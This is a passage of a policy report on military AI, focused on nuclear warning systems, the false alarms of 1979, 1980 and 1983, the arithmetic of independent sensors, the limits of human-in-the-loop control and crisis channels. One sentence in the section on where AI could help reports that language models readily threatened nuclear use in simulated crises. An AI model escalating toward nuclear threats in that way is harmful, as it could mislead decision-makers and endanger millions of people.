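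On scope and responsibility, JSP 936 therefore comes closer to the brigade's conditions than the American directive. But one senior officer for a whole service cannot watch every headquarters, so each tool still needs a named person near its users. Neither document is a statute, so the ministry or the Pentagon can change its own rules without a vote in the legislature. This makes it easier to keep the rules up to date with technology, but also easier to weaken a safeguard that has become inconvenient.

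### Early use or proof beforehand

People can die while commanders wait for proof, because the old system goes on making mistakes. In a memo of 28 September 2026 on defences against drones, the Pentagon told commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of use. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that the memo also allows interim approvals when tests point to a low or manageable risk. CSIS mainly proposes experimenting in American exercises, but it also argues that indefinite caution is not neutral, since Russia is learning from autonomous weapons in Ukraine. Some faults also appear only in real use, as Maven's did in the Ukrainian snow.

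Correcting faults in use works only if people notice them. Suppose the old system makes five serious errors a month. A new one will make two a month if it works well and 12 if it does not, and there is a 40 per cent chance that it does not. Testing the new system for three months while still using the old one would mean 15 errors. A headquarters that adopts the new system at once, and goes back to the old one after a month if the results are bad, can expect 12.4 errors over the same three months. One that would not notice bad results can expect 18. Early use is therefore better than waiting only if monitoring works.

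Twelve wrongful attacks in a month would stand out against the usual five, but missed threats and wrongly rejected warnings are harder to spot. Even a fault that someone has noticed can kill people before the correction arrives, as at Dhahran. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* describes an October letter in which Pentagon leaders said that competitions, exercises and combat performance would decide which autonomous weapons the military buys in large numbers. Combat is a realistic test, but relying on it is a weakness in the plan, because an error that occurs once in 1,000 uses could go unnoticed or kill people before it is corrected.

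The brigade can get some of the benefits of both approaches by running new software beside the old system without letting anyone act on its answers. At 60 clips a night for 50 nights, it would collect 3,000 cases from real operations. If the correlation between clips from the same night were again 0.1, these would provide about as much information as 435 independent tests. If none failed, the brigade could rule out failure rates above about 0.7 per cent in those conditions. That could justify using the software to sort film, where people can reverse a mistake, but would be weak support for letting the software decide whether a building is empty.

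A unit under daily drone attack cannot wait 50 nights for a better defence, so an interim approval makes sense there if the system has passed basic safety tests and no friendly or civilian aircraft are nearby. The September memo also stops the services from repeating a safety review for the same system and use unless an important change creates a new risk. This saves time safely only if officials count a move from desert to jungle, or from summer to winter, as such a change. Interim approvals should have an expiry date, because once a headquarters depends on a tool, its staff will find it hard to give up and can easily put off the remaining tests.

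## Nuclear warning and miscalculation between states

Nobody can test a nuclear warning system on a real nuclear missile attack, because there has never been one. Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) has to work the first time, and a mistake could kill millions of people.

The US military calls its basic requirement "always/never". The president's order must always reach the nuclear forces, even after an attack, and no weapon may ever go off by accident or without that order. Cortino and Murphy (2026), in *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, note that the two aims conflict. For example, an extra check that stops an unauthorised launch can also delay an authorised one.

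### The parts of NC3 and their replacements

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) connects sensors, command posts and communications links to the bombers, submarines and land-based missiles that carry nuclear weapons. Satellites detect the heat of a rocket engine within minutes of launch, and radars then track the missile in flight. Officers at several command posts compare the data and, if the threat looks real, bring in the US president, who alone can order the use of nuclear weapons. The order goes out as a short coded message. A land-based missile from Russia takes about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and a missile from a nearby submarine can take much less.

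The American nuclear command and control network has about 250 separate systems and last had a major upgrade in the 1980s. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), the Congressional Budget Office expects running and modernising it to cost $154 billion from 2025 to 2034.

| Job | Present system | Replacement | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect launches from space | Space-Based Infrared System satellites | Next-Generation Overhead Persistent Infrared satellites | First launch planned for 2026, and polar satellites for 2028 |
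| Carry protected messages | Advanced Extremely High Frequency satellites | Evolved Strategic Satcom satellites | By the 2030s |
| Command from the air if headquarters are lost | E-4B, a converted Boeing 747 | E-4C | Mid to late 2030s |
| Relay orders to submarines | E-6B, a converted Boeing 707 | E-130J | From the late 2020s, though the Navy is extending the E-6B's life to 2038 |

New equipment should break down less often, but it can also fail in new ways. Hays (2026) explains in *On the Precipice* that old analogue equipment is less exposed to some kinds of cyberattack, and that connecting it to digital parts creates weak points where the two meet. The Pentagon is also moving from a few large satellites, which one general called "big, fat, juicy targets", to many smaller ones, some of them commercial. An enemy would find it harder to destroy them all. But the present warning satellites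 have passed a strict certification for nuclear use, and many of the new ones have not. Hays asks how much weight officers should give to the new satellites' data. Data from an uncertified satellite could reasonably prompt officers to recheck the certified sensors, but should not count as confirmation of an attack.

### Where AI could help

AI could support many NC3 tasks without having any part in the decision to launch.

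| Task | What AI might do | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Tell a missile's heat from a fire or reflected sunlight | Mistake a rare natural event for a launch, or miss a new type of missile |
| Combining data | Match satellite and radar tracks of the same object | Present one faulty report as several that agree |
| Planning | Update the options as forces move | Leave out an option, such as waiting |
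| Communications | Route messages around a damaged link | Choose a route that an enemy has tampered with |
| Maintenance | Predict which parts will soon fail | Overlook a worn part |

Maintenance is the safest place to start using AI, because technicians can inspect the part themselves and usually have days to do it. Planning needs more care, since language models readily threatened nuclear use in simulated crises. Using AI to warn of attacks or combine data carries the most risk, because a mistake could reach the president within minutes and look like fact.

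It is uncertain how far governments have gone in adopting AI for NC3. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who founded Project Maven, wrote in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (September 2025) that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into NC3. But six months earlier General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, which is responsible for American nuclear forces, had told Congress that the command would use AI "to enable and accelerate human decision-making". Cotton also spoke of opportunities to use AI in the design of nuclear systems, and said he needed more data scientists. Shanahan may have been right that nobody had yet installed such tools, but Cotton's testimony suggests that the US intended to. Hays adds that the Pentagon is designing the new communications satellites so that it can add AI later.

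### The false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983

On 9 November 1979, data simulating a Soviet attack entered the live computers at NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command that warns of attacks on North America. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls this a distortion, because test software had somehow fed the regular warning display and NORAD could not reproduce the failure.

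*A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright, 2015) says the false attack had all the signs of an all-out strike on American command centres, bombers and missiles, and appeared at several headquarters at once. Ten fighters took off, as did the president's emergency command aircraft, without the president on board. The Union of Concerned Scientists reports that bomber crews boarded their planes, and that leaders stood down after six minutes because satellite data showed no missiles. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* says NORAD took eight minutes to be confident that there was no attack.

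Early on 3 June 1980, screens at Strategic Air Command, which then controlled the bombers and land-based missiles, showed two missiles coming from submarines, and eighteen seconds later they showed more. A faulty 46-cent chip at NORAD caused the false alert, according to the Senate report *Recent False Alerts from the Nation’s Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980). NORAD checked its lines by constantly sending messages in the same format as a real warning, with zeros for the number of missiles, and the chip changed some of the zeros to 2s. NORAD's staff could not see the error because they had no display of the outgoing messages.

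Strategic Air Command telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of a launch, but still told its bomber crews to start their engines. Within minutes, all the command posts had concluded that the data were wrong, because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow the pattern of a real attack, and different command posts were seeing different attacks. They could check the sensor data because the satellites and the main radars watching for submarine-launched missiles sent it directly to each command post as well as through NORAD. Three days later, the error recurred while NORAD was trying to reproduce it, and the bomber crews started their engines again.

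NORAD then changed the test messages so they no longer resembled warnings, and installed a display of everything it sent. Strategic Air Command told its duty officer to compare NORAD's data with direct sensor data, under most conditions, before alerting the crews. GAO's *NORAD’s Missile Warning System* (1981) adds that a separate test centre, built for $16 million after the 1979 alarm, kept test data away from the live computers.

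On 26 September 1983, the Soviet satellite warning system reported five American missiles. The usual explanation is that the satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for rocket flames. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, had orders to pass the warning up the chain of command, according to RFE/RL. Three weeks earlier, Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner, killing 269 people, and tension was high. Physics Today reports that Petrov judged the alarm false mainly because he expected an American first strike to involve far more than five missiles. He also distrusted the satellites, and nothing unusual appeared on ground radar, which would have picked up real missiles some minutes later.

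In 1980 and 1983, officers could judge a warning by whether the attack looked plausible. That approach would have misled them in 1979, because the test software had produced exactly the attack they expected. Evidence from sensors unaffected by the test data exposed the error.

People disagree about how dangerous these alarms were. Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had not been close to starting a nuclear war in June 1980, because people had judged the data correctly. But GAO told Congress in 1985 that the false warnings had brought American forces "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". These conclusions can both be right. No alarm in 1979 or 1980 led to the final type of conference, which includes the president, so a launch was still several steps away. But starting bomber engines is a reaction, and the Soviet Union might have noticed it. When journalists asked whether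 an American alert could set off a Soviet one, a US defence official could only say he hoped the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones.

From January 1979 to June 1980, the officers held 147 conferences about detections that might have threatened North America, or about two a week. This experience of dismissing alarms probably helped them in June 1980, but it could also have made them slow to recognise a real attack. Hart and Goldwater noticed "an air of confusion" after the staff had identified the data as false, and asked whether the staff could have handled a real attack that followed false data.

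### What one alarm proves

False alarms can outnumber real ones when attacks are rare, as in the Patriot example from Iraq, and nuclear attacks are far rarer. Suppose the chance of an attack in any one period is 1 in 1,000,000. Suppose also that the warning system detects 99.9 per cent of attacks and has a 1-in-10,000 chance of raising a false alarm in a period without one. If each period is an hour, the system would raise a false alarm about every 14 months.

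In a million such periods there will be about one attack, which the system will almost certainly detect, and about 100 false alarms. Only one alarm in 101, or 0.99 per cent, is therefore real. The chance that an alarm means an attack is *a* × *d* / (*a* × *d* + (1 − *a*) × *f*), where *a* is the chance of attack, *d* the chance of detecting one and *f* the chance of a false alarm.

If a second system is just as good and its errors are fully independent of the first system's, it will raise a false alarm in one in 10,000 of the periods when the first one does. The 100 false alarms then become 0.01 false double alarms, compared with one real attack, so when both systems raise an alarm, the chance of attack is 99 per cent.

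But suppose 10 of the 100 false alarms have a cause that affects both systems, such as a shared computer. Those 10 will appear on both, and only about one double alarm in 11 will be real.

| Evidence | Chance that an attack is under way |
|---|---|
| No information yet from either system | 0.0001% |
| One alarm | About 1% |
| One alarm, while an independent second system shows nothing | About 0.001% |
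| Two alarms with fully independent errors | About 99% |
| Two alarms, if 1 in 100 false alarms affects both systems | About 50% |
| Two alarms, if 1 in 10 false alarms affects both systems | About 9% |

A small overlap therefore destroys most of the value of a second alarm. The United States tries to avoid this by requiring warning data from two sources that work on different physical principles, such as satellites that detect heat and radars that detect the missile itself. But the data from the two sources has to stay separate until it reaches the person who decides. If one AI model combines the satellite and radar data and shows only its conclusion, a fault in the model can look like agreement between the two. Using two models does not solve this if both use the same data feed or were trained on the same simulated attacks. Officers need to see the data from each sensor directly, as they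 could in 1980.

They also need two kinds of sensor covering the same area. Hays reports that the United States has closed its southern-facing warning radars in Texas and Georgia, which leaves a gap in radar coverage. More infrared satellites would help detect an attack from the south, but they would not replace the independent check that radar provides.

The probability that an alarm is real also depends heavily on how likely an attack seemed beforehand. If leaders in a crisis put the chance at 1 in 1,000, a single alarm from the same system raises it to 91 per cent. If tension has led them to overestimate the danger, they could deliberately launch a nuclear attack in response to a false alarm. According to the National Security Archive, the political scientist Scott Sagan argues that officials might have reacted more strongly to the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 if relations with Moscow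 had been worse, or if a Soviet missile test had happened at the same moment.

These figures are invented, and nobody can measure the real ones. Showing that the false-alarm chance is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 independent periods without a false alarm. Confirming 99.9 per cent detection would take about 3,000 attacks without a miss, all of them simulated. An AI model trained on simulated attacks might also have given an especially high probability of attack in November 1979, when the false data came from a simulation.

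### Better information and more time

The case for AI in warning is that it could resolve some alarms faster and more reliably. On 3 October 1979, a radar reported a missile launched from a submarine off Oregon. The object was an old rocket body about to fall out of orbit. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom’s “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) describes how the Pentagon woke William Odom, a White House military aide, who wondered how to use "the remaining four or five minutes".

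NORAD kept the official list of objects in orbit, but GAO found that its computers were too weak to track most of them with the most accurate methods. A modern program might match a radar track to a known rocket body in seconds. This would not necessarily need AI, but AI could help when an object has broken up or changed course. Shanahan worries about AI in nuclear decisions but accepts that it could improve early warning, help verify arms-control agreements and make warheads safer. Hays thinks AI that combines data from many radars and satellites could detect missiles earlier and reduce false alarms.

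Faster analysis gives leaders more time only if their staff let them use it. If a missile takes 30 minutes to arrive and officers need eight to assess the warning, at most 22 minutes remain to make a decision and carry it out. If software cuts the assessment to two minutes, the president gains six minutes. But if planners respond by asking for a decision ten minutes after launch, the president has only eight minutes to think.

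Communications that survive an attack might give leaders more time than any warning software. A president who is sure that submarines will still receive orders after an attack has less reason to launch on a warning alone, and can wait to see whether anything explodes. The replacement aircraft and communications satellites are therefore important for preventing mistakes as well as for making retaliation possible. For the same reason, it is worrying that, according to Hays, work on the sensors that detect nuclear explosions has fallen behind.

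An adversary's AI could take that time away again. Shanahan warns that if software could reliably find submarines and mobile missile launchers, their owners might fear losing them in a first strike and feel pressure to fire first.

### False confidence

Shanahan worries most that AI will make leaders too sure of their information. An error could start in a system that has nothing to do with nuclear weapons. Suppose an image model at a regional headquarters mistakes fuel trucks for missile launchers. A language model puts "launchers dispersing" in a summary, an analyst uses the summary in a report, and the president's advisers read the report an hour before a satellite alarm. Perhaps nobody in the room knows that AI played any part. The report makes them think an attack is likely, and the calculation above shows how much that belief changes the meaning of one alarm.

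He therefore wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options, and to study how AI in ordinary military systems could affect nuclear decisions. Disclosure takes little effort and is worth doing, but almost everything will soon be labelled "AI-assisted". Stating which facts came only from a model and whether anyone had checked them would be more useful.

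An enemy could also create false confidence on purpose, for example with a fake recording of a leader announcing an attack. In 2025, Shanahan judged language models too unreliable for the analysis behind nuclear decisions. The models have improved a great deal since then, but they are still difficult to test for a nuclear crisis.

### Whether a human in the loop is enough

American policy is to keep a person in the loop for all actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The false alarms are the best evidence for this policy, since people stopped each of them. Defence Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter in 1980 that another malfunction might someday cause a false alert, but that "human safeguards" would prevent anything irreversible.

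The American officers and Petrov had advantages that a future officer might lack. The Americans had direct sensor data that contradicted the warning. Petrov had good reason to doubt the satellites and was prepared to depart from his orders. An officer who sees only an AI system's conclusion, with a high confidence score and three minutes left to decide, is also in the loop but has little to check that conclusion against.

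People in the loop can also follow procedures that make things worse. The officer who ordered bomber crews to start their engines in 1980 was following instructions to alert them at any indication of an attack. The Pacific Command's airborne command post took off that night after NORAD's commander had confirmed there was no threat.

The Soviet Perimeter system, developed in the 1980s, shows how little having people in the loop can guarantee. According to the National Security Archive, it could launch a semi-automatic strike under set conditions, such as nuclear explosions and lost contact with the leadership. A few people deep in a bunker would then fire rockets that transmitted launch orders to the missiles, but designers had settled most of the decision in advance.

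Human approval is necessary but not enough to prevent a mistaken launch. The word "informing" in the American policy is valuable because it covers the evidence given to the president as well as the launch order. To put this into practice, Strategic Command could require a person to check each AI conclusion that might change the president's decision, using a sensor the model does not control. It should also let any command post report doubts about an alarm, and show those doubts to the president.

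### How ordinary command and control affects nuclear stability

A conventional war could become nuclear because of damage to systems used mainly for conventional operations. According to Hays, the American satellites that carry nuclear orders mostly carry conventional messages. An enemy might jam one to stop a tank division, and Washington might think the enemy was preparing a nuclear strike. The Institute for Security and Technology's *NC3 Systems and Strategic Stability* warns that attacks on such shared systems could cause escalation that neither side intended. But a report by RAND, an American research organisation, argues that these risks are manageable, and that escalation could still happen even if governments separated the systems perfectly. That is probably right, but governments still need to tell an adversary which systems are especially dangerous to attack.

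In a 2026 study for the British foreign ministry, RAND Europe examined how non-nuclear command and control (C2) affects strategic stability, a condition in which no state thinks it can gain a decisive advantage by using force. It found that C2 is becoming faster and more connected, but also more vulnerable. Spreading C2 across many places can strengthen deterrence, because a force that can still respond after an attack is a less tempting target. But RAND Europe judged that current trends, on balance, are potentially destabilising. Armed forces depend on commercial satellites, cloud services and undersea cables that they do not control, and they are under pressure to decide faster with software that is hard to understand. A state that doubts its C2 would survive an attack may be tempted to strike first.

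RAND Europe also found that cyberattacks, jamming and strikes on important communications sites are fairly accessible ways to disrupt an enemy and are often hard to trace. If a headquarters loses its satellite link during a crisis, its staff may not know whether the cause is an enemy, a criminal or a software update. States may also misread each other because their political systems distribute authority differently. Democracies often spread it among several people, while more centralised states may prefer tightly controlled and automated chains of decision. For example, one side may mistake a local commander's action for one ordered by the capital.

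These findings are judgements about trends, and the study does not quantify the risk. But they suggest that a ministry should assess how a faster system would affect an adversary before buying it. A tool that helps a brigade find enemy headquarters sooner may reduce the brigade's mistakes but make the enemy more likely to panic.

### The 2024 statement and later commitments

At their November 2024 meeting, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons, as Cortino and Murphy report. The statement was a useful first step between two rivals, but it is not binding and has no means of verification. It also covers only the decision itself, so a government could keep to it while using AI to detect an attack, assess it and write the list of options.

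In a 2022 paper, the United States, Britain and France had gone further by also promising human control over actions that inform the decision, though the paper did not mention AI. The US State Department put similar words into a draft declaration on military AI but removed them from the final version.

Most later commitments are national. Under the US defence act for fiscal year 2025, AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the checks that an order is genuine and the requirement that people act to carry it out. This is a policy statement and sets no technical test. In 2025, Cotton repeated the promise to keep a human in the loop. In May 2026, Cortino and Murphy still found no legal framework binding nuclear-armed states to that principle.

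Governments could extend the 2024 statement without revealing secrets by promising that no AI system will be the only source of a nuclear warning, and that a person will see the original sensor data before any forces go on alert. Such promises would be hard for an adversary to verify, but they would give each country's own officials a standard to test against.

### Channels for explaining a false alarm

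A state that has raised its alert by mistake needs a quick way to explain this to its rivals. After the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, Washington and Moscow set up the Hotline, a direct link between them. In 1976 they agreed to send each other urgent messages about nuclear incidents, and in 1987 they established Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers. Hays writes that many measures of this kind had withered by the 2000s, and in January 2026 he described the remaining diplomatic ones as eroding. Public accounts do not show how well individual links were working later that year. RAND Europe recommends reliable crisis channels and considers them more achievable than binding treaties.

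A working link is of limited use if officials treat a message as an accusation. Five days after the 1979 alarm, Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote privately to Carter that the alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger". Pentagon and White House officials replied that his message was "inaccurate and unacceptable". A State Department adviser thought the reply was gratuitously insulting, and Moscow called it unsatisfactory.

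Governments can draft better answers in peacetime. A message might say that a computer fault has caused an alert, that bomber crews have started their engines but will not take off, and that another message will follow in ten minutes. Because AI can now imitate a leader's voice, the two sides also need to agree on how to prove that a message is genuine. They should regularly rehearse the exchange with the duty officers who would send and receive the messages.
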